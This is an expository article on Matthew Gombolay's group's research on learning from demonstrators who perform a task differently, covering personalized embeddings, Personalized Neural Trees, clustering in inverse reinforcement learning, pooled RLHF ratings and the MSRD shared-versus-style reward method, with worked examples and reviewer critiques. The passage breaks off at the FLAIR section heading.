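# Matthew Gombolay's work on learning from people who demonstrate a task in different ways

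## Why differences between demonstrators matter

Learning from demonstration means training a machine on examples of people doing a task, or on their corrections, instead of programming it. Matthew Gombolay, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, studies how to train machines this way when people do the same task differently or make different errors in teaching it. With Rohan Paleja, Letian Chen, Mariah Schrum and others, he has built methods that learn from a group of people while still fitting each member.

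### Policies and rewards

A demonstrator is a person whose actions or corrections a machine learns from. The machine receives a record of situations and actions, such as where a car was, how the driver turned the wheel, and where the car was a moment later. From that record it can try to recover a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. It can instead try to recover a reward function, which scores situations and actions to represent the demonstrator's goal.

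Imitation learning learns a policy directly from demonstrations. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and searches for the policy that collects the most reward.

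A copied policy depends heavily on the conditions under which people demonstrated, and a slight change in those conditions can break it, as Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) argue in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*. A reward function describes the goal, which carries over better to new conditions. But demonstrations don't determine a single reward function, because infinitely many make any given behaviour optimal, including the one that is zero everywhere. Maximum-entropy IRL, a common way to resolve this ambiguity, assumes that the probability of a course of action grows exponentially with its total reward, and then looks for the reward function that makes the demonstrations most probable.

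Both approaches usually assume that demonstrators are homogeneous. Imitation learning treats all the demonstrations as coming from one policy, and IRL treats all the demonstrators as seeking one reward, so any remaining differences count as noise. Demonstrators are heterogeneous when their differences are systematic, meaning that different people reliably do or teach the task in different ways.

### The overtaking example

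Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, give the example of drivers who teach a car to pass a slower one. Some drivers pass on the left and some on the right. A learning algorithm that treats all drivers as alike either averages the two behaviors and drives into the car ahead, or learns one of them and passes only on that side.

The arithmetic is short. Code steering left as −1 and right as +1, and suppose half the drivers do each. A learner that predicts a single number $\hat a$ and minimises the average squared error faces the loss

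$$\tfrac12(\hat a+1)^2+\tfrac12(\hat a-1)^2=\hat a^2+1,$$

which is smallest at $\hat a=0$, straight ahead. Committing to either side gives a loss of 2, against 1 for the collision. More data won't help, because a million drivers split the same way put the minimum in the same place. A learner that picks one side avoids the crash but ignores half the drivers.

*Heterogeneous Learning from Demonstration* (Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) cites work from 1992 in which several pilots flew the same flight plan. Averaging their trajectories gave worse results than using a single trajectory, and it was more practical to learn from one pilot and discard the others' data.

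However, one of the four reviewers of *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, objected to the overtaking example and called the claim untrue in general. A single driver who passes left or right at random would cause the same failure. On this view, the fault lies in predicting the one action that minimises error instead of modelling the probability of each action.

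About the crash, the reviewer is right. A learner that outputs 50% left, 50% right and 0% straight ahead never steers into the slower car, and it needs no notion of who was driving. (Paleja and colleagues' own method outputs a probability for each action too, so the collision isn't really the problem that their method solves.)

But the distribution doesn't show whether each driver has a consistent preference, which matters to the person in the car. Suppose that in one group of a hundred drivers, fifty always pass on the left and fifty always pass on the right, while in another group of a hundred, everyone tosses a coin each time. The pooled data look the same, and the best pooled prediction for both groups is 50/50. Knowing who is driving doesn't improve the prediction for the coin-tossers, but it determines the side for the drivers with fixed habits. A car that draws at random gives each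 of those drivers the wrong side half the time. To tell the groups apart, a learner has to keep track of who did what and estimate the probability of an action given both the situation and the person. Gombolay's group does this with a personal embedding, a short list of learned numbers that represents how one demonstrator differs from the others.

The reviewer's point is still a reasonable caution. If most of the variation in how people do a task is random, modeling each person adds parameters without improving accuracy. Determining whether it is random requires data from that task.

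### What pooling does to an inferred preference

Rewards suffer from pooling in a less visible way, since nothing need crash. Suppose a learner fits one reward function to everyone's overtaking choices under the exponential assumption above. With $r_L$ and $r_R$ for the rewards of passing left and right, the probability of passing left is

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{e^{r_L}}{e^{r_L}+e^{r_R}}.$$

If half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right, the best fit gives both sides the same reward, $r_L=r_R$, as if the side didn't matter. But every driver may care a good deal about which side to pass on, in which case the inferred reward describes none of them.

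If 80% now pass on the left, the best fit becomes $r_L-r_R=\ln 4\approx1.39$, so the inferred reward includes a bonus for going left. Presumably the drivers all want to get past without a collision, and passing on the left is just a habit most of them have. The pooled choices don't separate this goal from the majority's habit, so the habit is inferred as part of the goal. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction with tennis, where all players want to win but some serve and volley while others counter-punch. Their method splits the reward into a shared part and a part specific to each style.

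In an early experiment on how much mixed intentions hurt learning, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011, *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*) had a person drive a simulated highway in four roles. One avoided both collisions and going off the road, one avoided only collisions, one hit every car but stayed on the road, and one hit every car and didn't mind leaving the road. The learner then had to infer the intention behind the second role from between ten seconds and two minutes of driving. Grouping the earlier recordings by inferred intention worked much better than mixing them. This is plausible because two roles avoid collisions and two seek them, so an equal mixture gives almost no evidence about whether collisions are bad.

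*Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) reports a starker gap. It used 25 aggressive and 25 evasive driving demonstrations, all generated by a heuristic controller rather than by people. The likelihood was 0.041 when the algorithm separated the behaviours, and on the order of $10^{-6}$ with a single reward. Both experiments used drivers designed to behave differently, so they show that pooling demonstrations can go badly wrong, but not how often it does with ordinary people doing ordinary tasks.

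### Sorting people into types

The obvious remedy is to sort the demonstrators into types and learn one model for each. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did this with expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between guessing the groups and fitting them:

- Start with $K$ random reward functions.
- For each recording, compute the probability that each reward function produced it.
- Refit every reward function by IRL, weighting each recording by that probability, and repeat.

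A person has to choose $K$ beforehand. In 2012, Choi and Kim removed that requirement in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* by using a Dirichlet process. In this probability model, a recording tends to join a group in proportion to the group's size but always has some chance of starting a new one. They measured each method's loss, which is how much worse the learned behaviour did than the best possible behaviour, judged by the driver's true reward. On a simulated highway with three kinds of driver, their method had a loss of 0.35. Expectation-maximization had a loss of 0.89 when it could use up to six groups and 4.53 when it could use up to three, the true number. Fitting each recording on its own had a loss of 0.52.

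With a limit of three, the algorithm formed 2.2 groups on average, so it often merged drivers who wanted different things, and the resulting 4.53 was nearly nine times worse than not grouping anybody. Choi and Kim also found that in a small grid world, with few recordings per person, neither grouping method did much better than treating each recording separately.

In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, a 2014 preprint of work that appeared in 2015, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues applied clustering to people working with a physical robot. Eighteen people placed screws for the robot to drill, after swapping roles with it to show how they wanted the drilling done. The algorithm found a "safe" type, who wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and an "efficient" type, who wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in. These groups matched an expert's hand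 labels 96.5% of the time, which Nikolaidis and colleagues attributed to the clear separation between the two types. The robot then learned a reward function for each type and, with a new partner, updated its estimate of the partner's type from what they did.

Clustering assumes that people vary a lot in detail but follow only a few high-level strategies. Where that holds, clustering is sensible. Where it doesn't, Gombolay's group objects that clustering leaves each model with less data. If $k$ types are equally common, each model learns from about $1/k$ of the demonstrations. Paleja and Gombolay give the example of a robot scrub nurse, which should hand a surgeon the right instrument without waiting for a request. If the surgeons are divided into interns, residents and attending surgeons, the residents' model learns nothing about surgery in general from the other two groups. It also still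 treats all residents as identical. In the highway example, each group's model has to learn separately, from its own share of the data, that crashes are bad.

Paleja and Gombolay tested this on recorded games of StarCraft II, a strategy game played in real time, by predicting what players would do next. They set the prediction loss of one ordinary neural network trained on all the data at 100%:

| Model | Loss |
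|---|---|
| Three networks, one per cluster of gameplay data | 161.6% |
| One network with a personal embedding | 101.6% |
| One network with memory of the game so far | 98.9% |
| One network with memory and a personal embedding | 87.2% |

Splitting the data did far more harm here than ignoring the differences between players. The embedding helped only when combined with memory. These results come from one game and a fairly crude kind of clustering, which grouped the gameplay data themselves, whereas Babeş-Vroman and colleagues grouped recordings by inferred goal. They are therefore stronger evidence against splitting scarce data among networks that need a lot of it than against clustering in general. Clustering is still in use. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, grouped 53 demonstrations by students using tutoring software according to their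 hidden reward functions, learned one policy per group, and predicted the students' decisions better than the baseline methods did.

### Pooled ratings of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. The usual reward model has the same form as the overtaking formula, with two answers in place of two sides of the road and a single reward for all raters, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like caveats, so training on the average optimises for directness.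 Raters also use a 0–100 scale differently, and according to *PEBS* (2026) a naively pooled model then fits an average rater who matches no actual rater. Clustering raters helped little in at least one test. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 raters of Reddit summaries into two groups and picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, against 52.1% for the pooled model and 50% for guessing. Liu and colleagues think the harder problem is deciding, before fitting any model, whose preference to estimate: the average person's, a subgroup's, an individual's, or some robust compromise. Some disagreement may not reflect a difference in values at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some ratings reflect only weak preferences, or none, in which case a personal model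 would reproduce noise.

### Gombolay's "spherical human"

In *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, a 2024 overview for the artificial intelligence conference IJCAI, Gombolay warns against assuming a "spherical human", after the joke about the physicist who begins by assuming a spherical cow. He writes that researchers typically treat people as "oracles" with no cognitive biases, and he counts this among the reasons why robots that learn from people have stayed in the laboratory. People's accounts of what they are doing don't match what they do. Experts may not think in rules that they could state, and their strategies are diverse and suboptimal. People in general also don't understand how a robot perceives the world or makes decisions.

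Demonstrators may do a task differently because they have different preferences or because they make mistakes. A robot should respect the preferences and correct the mistakes, but the two can look identical in a recording. This is why Gombolay's group works partly on estimating each demonstrator's errors.

Gombolay divides alignment between people and robots into two problems. Aligning behaviour means finding a policy that takes the actions the person would want, given what the robot observes. Aligning values means inferring the outcomes the person wants and the constraints on reaching them. He holds that a robot needs both. In the overtaking case, a car that has only copied its owner's swerve to the left gets stuck when the left lane closes. If it has learned only that its owner wants to get past safely, it may pass on the side the owner hates.

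Gombolay accepts that, for the pilots, learning a separate policy for each person can be more practical than pooling their demonstrations. He objects that every new user would then have to train a robot from scratch. He wants the robot to draw on the demonstrations a whole cohort has already given and still match the individual more closely than pooling would allow.

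## Personalized Neural Trees: inferring how each person decides

Personalized Neural Trees, which Gombolay's group presented at NeurIPS in 2020, learn one decision tree for a set of people and an embedding for each person. The method developed from earlier work on scheduling.

### Learning from chosen and rejected tasks

In *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues tried to capture the rules of thumb that experts use to assign workers to tasks under deadlines. These experts can usually list the factors they consider, but find it harder to explain how they weigh them.

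The learner is trained on comparisons between pairs of tasks. If an expert schedules task $i$ while task $j$ waits, the learner subtracts task $j$'s features (deadline, distance and so on) from task $i$'s, adds features of the overall situation, and labels the result 1. It labels the reverse comparison 0. A classifier trained on such pairs predicts which of any two tasks the expert would put first, and the task that wins the most comparisons comes next. Another classifier predicts whether to start that task now or wait.

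On schedules from a hand-written rule, a decision tree trained this way picked the right task at the right time in 95% of cases and correctly stayed idle in 96%. The researchers then tested the method on a game in which people launch decoys against incoming missiles. Trained on 15 successful games, the model averaged 87,540 points against 74,728 for the human players, and it beat the players' average in 12 of 16 scenarios. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it learned only from games in which the player stopped every missile but was compared with the average of all players. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), the journal version, added a hospital data set.

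All of this assumed one kind of expert. The hand-written rule switched between three heuristics, but it chose between them using information available to the learner, such as how fast the workers moved. If two experts in the same situation prefer different tasks, their comparisons contradict each other.

### Embeddings for schedulers and StarCraft players

Paleja and Gombolay (2019), in *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration*, removed those visible clues, so that mock schedulers seemed to disagree for no reason. They then gave a neural network a personal embedding as an extra input. Training adjusts the network's weights on everyone's data and each embedding on that person's data. For someone new, the weights stay fixed and only the embedding changes. (They call the embeddings Bayesian, but the update rule keeps a single best estimate per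 person, not a probability distribution.)

Early on, a new person's embedding is mostly wrong and can make predictions worse, so Paleja and Gombolay let an ordinary network make the predictions until the embedding stops changing. They also added the chosen-versus-rejected comparisons, which made the embedding network about four times as good at predicting the next scheduled task. Comparisons alone can therefore account for a lot of improvement, which matters for the later results because those combine comparisons with embeddings.

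On StarCraft II, the embedding alone cut the prediction loss by almost 10% relative to an ordinary network, while memory of the game so far cut it by about 1%. This conflicts with the pair's short paper on the same game, where the embedding helped only when combined with memory. The results may differ because the short paper introduced the embedding only towards the end of training. The size of the benefit seems to depend a good deal on how one trains the network.

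They also tried to reuse an embedding. One network learned a player's embedding by predicting actions, then passed it to a second network that predicted how well the player would end up doing. The embedding didn't help, and when the second network had memory, it did worse than one without the embedding. An embedding of this kind therefore locates a person relative to others for one particular network, and is not a profile that can be moved to another.

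### Inside the tree

*Personalized Apprenticeship Learning from Heterogeneous Decision-Makers* (Paleja, Silva and Gombolay, 2019) then put the embedding into a tree, partly so that people could read the result. The NeurIPS paper developed this version.

An ordinary decision tree is a sequence of yes/no tests that ends in an action. Gradient descent can't train it, because a small change to a threshold usually changes nothing in the output. A soft tree gets around this by giving each test a probability of coming out true. In Paleja and colleagues' version, the input $x=[s,\omega_p]$ joins the situation $s$ to the embedding $\omega_p$ of person $p$, and decision node $i$ computes

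$$y_i=\sigma\big[\alpha\,\psi_i\cdot(\beta_i\circ x-\phi_i)\big],\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\beta_i$ scales each feature ($\circ$ is element-by-element multiplication), and $\phi_i$ holds the threshold subtracted from each. The vector $\psi_i$ sets how much each feature counts at this node, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the probability rises from 0 to 1. The result $y_i$ is the probability of taking the "true" branch.

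Each leaf holds a probability for every action. The tree multiplies the branch probabilities along the path to a leaf, which gives the probability of ending up there, and averages the leaves with those weights. With a single node and two leaves, this is

$$P(a)=y\,p_{1,a}+(1-y)\,p_{2,a}.$$

Every node takes the embedding as input, so the tree can follow different branches for two people in the same situation. All other parameters are shared, so the tree can learn from the pooled data that, say, two workers can't occupy the same spot.

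The comparisons from 2016 return with the embedding attached. If person $p$ chose action $a$ over $a'$, the training example is

$$z_{a,a'}=[\omega_p,\ \bar x,\ x_a-x_{a'}]\quad\text{with label }1,$$

where $\bar x$ describes the overall situation and $x_a$ the action. The reversed pair gets label 0. One choice among 20 tasks yields 38 examples, which is helpful when demonstrations are scarce.

One reviewer of Paleja and colleagues' paper objected that this counts every unchosen action as rejected, when the person might have been just as happy with another. The group replied that the method tolerates some wrong choices in the demonstrations. Their supplementary tests with 2, 5 and 15 schedules partly support this, since accuracy fell gradually as errors increased. But more data didn't offset the errors as it usually does. They suspect that errors make it harder to place more people compactly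 in the embedding space.

### Making the embedding matter

So far, the tree could learn to predict actions without using the embedding. Paleja and colleagues therefore train a second network alongside it to estimate the embedding from the situation and the tree's predicted action. If its estimates are accurate, the behaviour must carry information about the embedding.

The formal quantity is the mutual information between the embedding $\omega$ and the behaviour $\tau$. It equals $H(\omega)-H(\omega\mid\tau)$, where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. To compute it, one would need the true probability $P(\omega\mid\tau)$ of each embedding given the behaviour, which nobody has. The second network supplies an approximation $q$ based on single situations $s$ and actions $a$, and

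$$H(\omega)-H(\omega\mid\tau)\ \ge\ H(\omega)+\mathbb E\big[\log q(\omega\mid s,a)\big].$$

The inequality holds because, on average, no distribution gives the true value a higher log-probability than the correct distribution does. The average difference between the two log-probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative. Better guesses therefore raise the lower bound on the mutual information.

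If $q$ is a normal distribution of fixed width, then $\log q$ is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between the guess and the embedding, so raising the floor amounts to reducing squared error. In the experiments the group set the width to zero, which turns the guess $\hat\omega_p$ into a single point. The published algorithm adds the two losses,

$$J=\text{CrossEntropy}(\hat a,a)+|\hat\omega_p-\omega_p|,$$

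and each gradient step on $J$ updates the tree, the second network and the embedding together. (The pseudocode has a plain distance where the text describes a squared one.)

The loss leaves out $H(\omega)$, the spread of the embeddings. This matters because the embeddings are learned rather than drawn from a fixed distribution. If everybody had the same embedding, the second network could predict it perfectly, but the mutual information would be zero. Only training the model to predict people's actions makes the embeddings differ. This may be why the group got good results on the two harder tasks by training the tree first and adding the second network later, though they report that only as an empirical finding.

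InfoGAIL, a 2017 imitation method, had already used mutual information to discover styles of behaviour, but it represented each style with a discrete code. Continuous embeddings don't require anyone to fix the number of styles in advance. The group later used the same idea in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) to represent how people give corrections.

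### Adapting to a new person

A new person's embedding starts at the average of the training embeddings. The tree predicts an action, the person acts, and a gradient step on the prediction error adjusts the embedding. This update doesn't use the second network, and the tree stays frozen. If the tree changed too, it could overfit to a few observations, and the learned link between embeddings and behaviour could drift.

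An invented example with a one-number embedding $w$ shows how the updates work. Let $P(\text{act})=\sigma(2wz)$, where $z$ describes the situation. People with positive $w$ tend to act when $z$ is positive, and people with negative $w$ do the reverse. With a step size of 1, the update is

$$w\leftarrow w+2z\,\big(y-P(\text{act})\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person acted and 0 if not. Start from $w=0$.

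- The person acts at $z=1$. The model had predicted 0.50, so $w$ moves to $0+2(1-0.5)=1$.
- The person doesn't act at $z=-0.5$. The model had given acting a probability of $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, so $w$ moves to about 1.27.

After two observations, the predicted probability of acting at $z=1$ has risen from 0.50 to 0.93. The second observation changes $w$ less than the first because the model had already assigned it a fairly high probability.

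### Turning it into a readable tree

Paleja and colleagues convert the trained soft tree into an ordinary one by keeping only the largest entry of $\psi_i$ at each node, so that the node tests a single feature. They also let $\alpha$ go to infinity, which turns the gradual probability into a yes or no, and reduce each leaf to its most probable action.

The resulting tree is easy to follow, except at nodes that test a component of the embedding. A test such as "is the second embedding number above 0.4?" means little to a reader unless somebody has worked out what that number represents. The readable tree also can't infer an embedding, because its hard yes/no tests give no useful gradient. In Paleja and colleagues' experiments, the soft tree had to run beforehand or alongside it to supply the embedding.

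### The three main tests

The simplest test has two hidden types of demonstrator. Each sees $x$, which is 0 or 1, and a random number $z$ from a normal distribution. One type answers 1 when $x=1$ and $z\ge0$, the other answers 1 when $x=1$ and $z<0$, and each answers 0 in all other cases.

In the scheduling test, two workers must complete 20 tasks that involve deadlines, waiting times and travel. Mock schedulers rank the tasks by a formula that weighs deadline, distance and task number, with randomly drawn weights hidden from the learner. The models train on 150 schedules and are then tested on new schedulers.

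The taxi test comes closer to how real people decide. A driver chooses between a city, where a passenger is always waiting but traffic can take up to an hour, and a village, which has no traffic but where the wait for a passenger can be just as long. The group collected 98 strategies, which people wrote as decision trees, and dropped 28 that didn't produce successful trips. The remaining 70 each generated 25 trips for training and 25 for testing. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts new trips by people already in the training data, which is easier than predicting trips by people it hasn't seen.

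The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Two-type task | Scheduling | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Neural Tree | 97.30% | 96.13% | 88.22% |
| Soft tree without embeddings | 55.28% | 52.35% | 76.70% |
| Ordinary decision tree | 55.76% | 32.4% | 74.9% |

On the two harder tasks, the soft tree without embeddings was the best of the non-readable baselines. For the two-type task, the paper gives 95.30% in its text but 97.30% in its table. Both are near the highest possible expected score, which is 97.5% because even a perfect learner has to guess the first time $x=1$ in each 20-step test schedule.

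The baselines' scores on this task, about 55%, are stranger. A learner that can't tell the types apart should always be right when $x=0$ and right half the time when $x=1$, if the types are equally common. Its score would then be $1-P(x=1)/2$, which is 75% if $x$ is evenly split. Always answering 0 would achieve the same score, so either the baselines did worse than that simple rule, or $x$ was 1 about nine times in ten. The task's definition gives no probability for $x$, but the 2019 draft assumes that the two answers are about equally common, which requires $x$ to be 1 nearly all the time. If so, the baselines were close to guessing, as expected of models that can't identify the person.

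Scheduling gives the strongest result, and converting the tree to its readable form raised the accuracy to 99.66%. One reviewer suggested that the simpler tree overfits less. But the scheduling result doesn't isolate the embedding's effect, because the ordinary tree in the table lacked both embeddings and comparisons. The 2016 method does use comparisons, but it seems to have been tested at a disadvantage. According to Paleja and colleagues' supplement, its comparisons contained only labels identifying the tasks, whereas the new method's contained task information such as distance and availability. The supplement describes using only labels as the original practice, but Gombolay and colleagues had compared tasks by their features.

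On the taxi task, the readable tree fell to 77.73%, only about a point above the best non-readable baseline. In an earlier draft, three different baselines all scored exactly 76.69%, which suggests they were all predicting the same common behaviour. The conversion therefore seems to lose most of what the soft tree had learned about individual drivers. For this task, at least, users have to choose between a model they can read and one that fits the person.

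In a test reported in the supplement, ten people moved a robot arm by hand to demonstrate four table tennis strokes, and the models predicted which of six directions the arm would mainly move in next. Personalized Neural Trees got 59.60% right, compared with 36.70% for InfoGAIL and 18.14% for an ordinary network. The test did not measure whether the robot could return a ball.

InfoGAIL normally learns by letting its policy act in a simulated environment while another network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The group also ran it without a simulator, because many real settings don't have one. That is a fair reason to want a method that works without one, as Personalized Neural Trees do, but it leaves the scores as weak evidence that the trees would beat InfoGAIL where a simulator exists. Elsewhere in the same paper, the group did use an environment to show that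 starting from a Personalized Neural Tree improves DAgger, a method in which the machine acts, a person labels what it should have done, and the machine retrains on those labels.

### What the reviewers questioned

One reviewer of the paper by Paleja and colleagues thought the test tasks might simply suit trees. The group answered with the two tree baselines in the table and reported that an ordinary tree did poorly even with the learned embeddings as extra inputs. The reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's score.

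The same reviewer wanted to know how the learned policies differ from person to person, for example whether the taxi goes to different places first for different drivers. The group explained how the embedding updates and pointed to a diagram of a converted tree, but the reviewer replied that this didn't answer the question. I think a reader hoping to learn about people's preferences would see this as an important gap, because accuracy shows that the embedding helps prediction but not which preference it has picked up.

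Another reviewer asked the group not to call the taxi data "real-world", since the task is a toy grid world. The group replied that people had submitted diverse strategies, and kept the label in the published paper. The differences between the strategies are real, since people wrote them. But the data doesn't come from actual driving, and writing out a decision tree probably makes people more consistent than they would be when driving.

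The readability study drew the sharpest criticism. In an online survey with 35 responses, university students worked out by hand what a small readable tree and a small neural network would do with given inputs. They were quicker and more accurate with the tree, and rated it more interpretable. A reviewer found this unsurprising, because a tree takes far fewer calculations, and noted that nobody would use a neural network that way in practice. It would be more useful to test whether seeing the tree helps people notice and fix its mistakes. The group agreed to describe the result more narrowly, as showing that people can simulate the tree more easily, but defended the ratings by arguing that every participant judged both models. That makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show what the students took "interpretable" to mean.

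The reviewer also asked how good the resulting schedules were. The group had no measure of quality and could only check agreement with the mock schedulers' choices. Agreement was 96%, but the remaining 4% could still include a serious mistake.

Paleja and colleagues warn about privacy and about people who are missing from the training data. Freezing the tree makes the second problem harder to fix. A new person's embedding can select among the ways of deciding that the tree has learned to represent. If nobody in the training data decided as this person does, there may be no embedding that fits, however long the system observes them.

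## Separating a shared goal from personal style: MSRD and FLAIR

A Personalized Neural Tree predicts what a person will do, but it doesn't separate what the person wants to achieve from how they like to do it. Chen and colleagues attempted that separation with Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), which learns a task reward that all demonstrators share and a style reward for each way of doing the task. Gombolay's group later extended the idea with FLAIR, for demonstrations that arrive one at a time, and DROID, for recordings of people planning routes for a Mars rover.

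### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem called reward ambiguity. Suppose one driver gets a reward for arriving home. Another gets the same reward, but also gains a point for every kilometre they move closer to home and loses a point for every kilometre they move further away. The extra points depend only on where the trip starts and ends, so both drivers choose the same route. Someone who sees only the route can't tell which reward the driver has. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gets a definite answer only by fixing a convention beforehand, such as the reward of one reference action in every situation.

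Chen and colleagues argue that varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. A driver who always passes on the left doesn't show whether passing on the left is part of the goal. If another driver passes on the right and does just as well, it probably isn't. The argument depends on all the demonstrators putting completing the task ahead of their own style.

Later theory supports part of this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) showed that adding several imperfect demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, removed the need for the optimal one. They assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour, and discard every reward under which any demonstrator would exceed their limit.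 Adding a demonstrator therefore either shrinks the set of possible rewards or leaves it unchanged.

In their grid world with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew just one. Judged by the learned reward, the truly best behaviour had a shortfall of 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data, the shortfall only fell from 0.564 to 0.550. So variety among demonstrators helped only when the method could use their differences. Some ambiguity remains however many people demonstrate, because the demonstrations never rule out a reward that values everything equally. MSRD has no such limits to work with, and it treats departures from the shared reward as preferences instead of shortfalls.

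### How MSRD learns two rewards at once

For style $i$, MSRD models the total reward as

$$R_i(s,a)=R_{\text{task}}(s,a)+\alpha_i\,R_{\text{style},i}(s,a),$$

where the weight $\alpha_i$ is set in advance. Chen and colleagues defend the simple sum by pointing out that engineers often build rewards this way. The standard reward for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, adds up forward speed, a bonus for staying alive and a penalty on its actions.

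Training builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), in which a reward network learns to tell the demonstrations from a policy's own attempts. The estimated probability that an action came from a demonstrator is

$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $f$ is the learned reward and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability of taking that action. If $e^f=0.6$ and $\pi=0.2$, then $D=0.75$. Training raises $f$ on demonstrated actions and lowers it on the policy's actions, while reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards actions with high $f$. If the two become indistinguishable, $D$ is one half everywhere and $e^f=\pi$.

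MSRD puts the total reward $R_i$ in place of $f$ and goes through the styles in turn:

- Run the current policy for that style and collect its attempts.
- Draw the same number of demonstrations in that style.
- Update the task reward and that style's reward to tell the two sets apart, with a penalty on the size of the style reward.
- Score the attempts with the total reward and improve the policy.

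Demonstrations in every style update the same task reward. A penalty keeps the style rewards small, so whatever the styles have in common should end up in the task reward.

### What the shared part contains

In an invented example, an action has a total reward of 3 under one style and 1 under another, and both weights are 1. If the shared part is $c$, the style parts must be $3-c$ and $1-c$. Every value of $c$ gives the same total rewards and fits the behaviour equally well, so the choice of $c$ depends on the penalty.

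| Shared part | Style parts | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 and −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 and −2 | 2 | 4 |

A squared penalty picks 2. An absolute penalty rules out 0 but ties for every value from 1 to 3, so the result depends on something incidental, such as the network's starting point. Chen and colleagues' equation has the norm of a single number, which is its absolute value, but their text calls the term "L2-regularization", which usually means a squared penalty. (The weights don't break the tie. Under an absolute penalty they cancel, because a style network with a larger weight can output proportionally smaller numbers.)

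With more styles, equally weighted squared penalties make the shared part the mean of the styles' values, and absolute penalties make it the median. Either way, it matches the goal only if the style preferences cancel out. In the overtaking example, suppose drivers who pass on the left value that side at +1 and the others value it at −1. If the drivers are labeled "left" or "right", the mean is zero even when 80% of them pass on the left, because MSRD counts each style once. This improves on pooled IRL, which would infer a bonus for the left. But if each of ten drivers has a separate label and eight pass on the left, the mean is 0.6 and the median is 1.

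If every demonstrator passes on the left, no penalty can separate that habit from the goal. The averaging also works only where the styles overlap. In a situation that only one style reaches, the penalty is smallest when the shared part includes that style's whole reward. Calling the shared part "the goal" therefore assumes that the demonstrators have nothing else in common and that their styles vary enough to show it.

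### Simulated styles and a table tennis robot

Chen and colleagues first tested MSRD on two simulated tasks with known rewards: balancing a pole on a moving cart, in 20 styles, and moving the hopper forward, by hopping or crawling. They then used the learned task reward to score new runs of varying quality and compared these scores with the true ones.

| Correlation with the true reward | MSRD | AIRL |
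|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pole balancing | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Style rewards, pole balancing (mean) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Style reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Style reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

For the task reward, AIRL learned from all the styles together, and for the style rewards, it learned from each style separately. On pole balancing, the task reward peaked with the pole nearly upright, while one style reward favoured leaning left and another leaning right, matching the demonstrations. The style result is less secure than the task result because its p-value of .0428 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would miss the usual 5% threshold.

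The test also suited the method. An algorithm generated the demonstrations by maximising the task reward plus a reward for behaving differently from the other styles, and MSRD assumes that demonstrators maximise this kind of sum. People's preferences may not take that form. For instance, a surgeon might care about speed only once the patient is stable.

For the physical test, ten graduate students moved a robot arm by hand to show it three table tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot struck 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward averaged 1.476 on the original demonstrations and 1.284 on copies altered so that the return failed, which is some evidence that the reward captured the goal. The test provides little evidence about personal preferences, though, because the researchers told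 the students which stroke to play and kept only successful returns that closely resembled it.

Outside the laboratory, someone would have to label each demonstration with its style. Every demonstrator would also have to be nearly optimal at the task, or the style reward could encode their mistakes as preferences. Chen's thesis *Robot Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2020), which Gombolay supervised, treats differences in skill as a separate problem with its own algorithms.

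### FLAIR: reusing what earlier people taught

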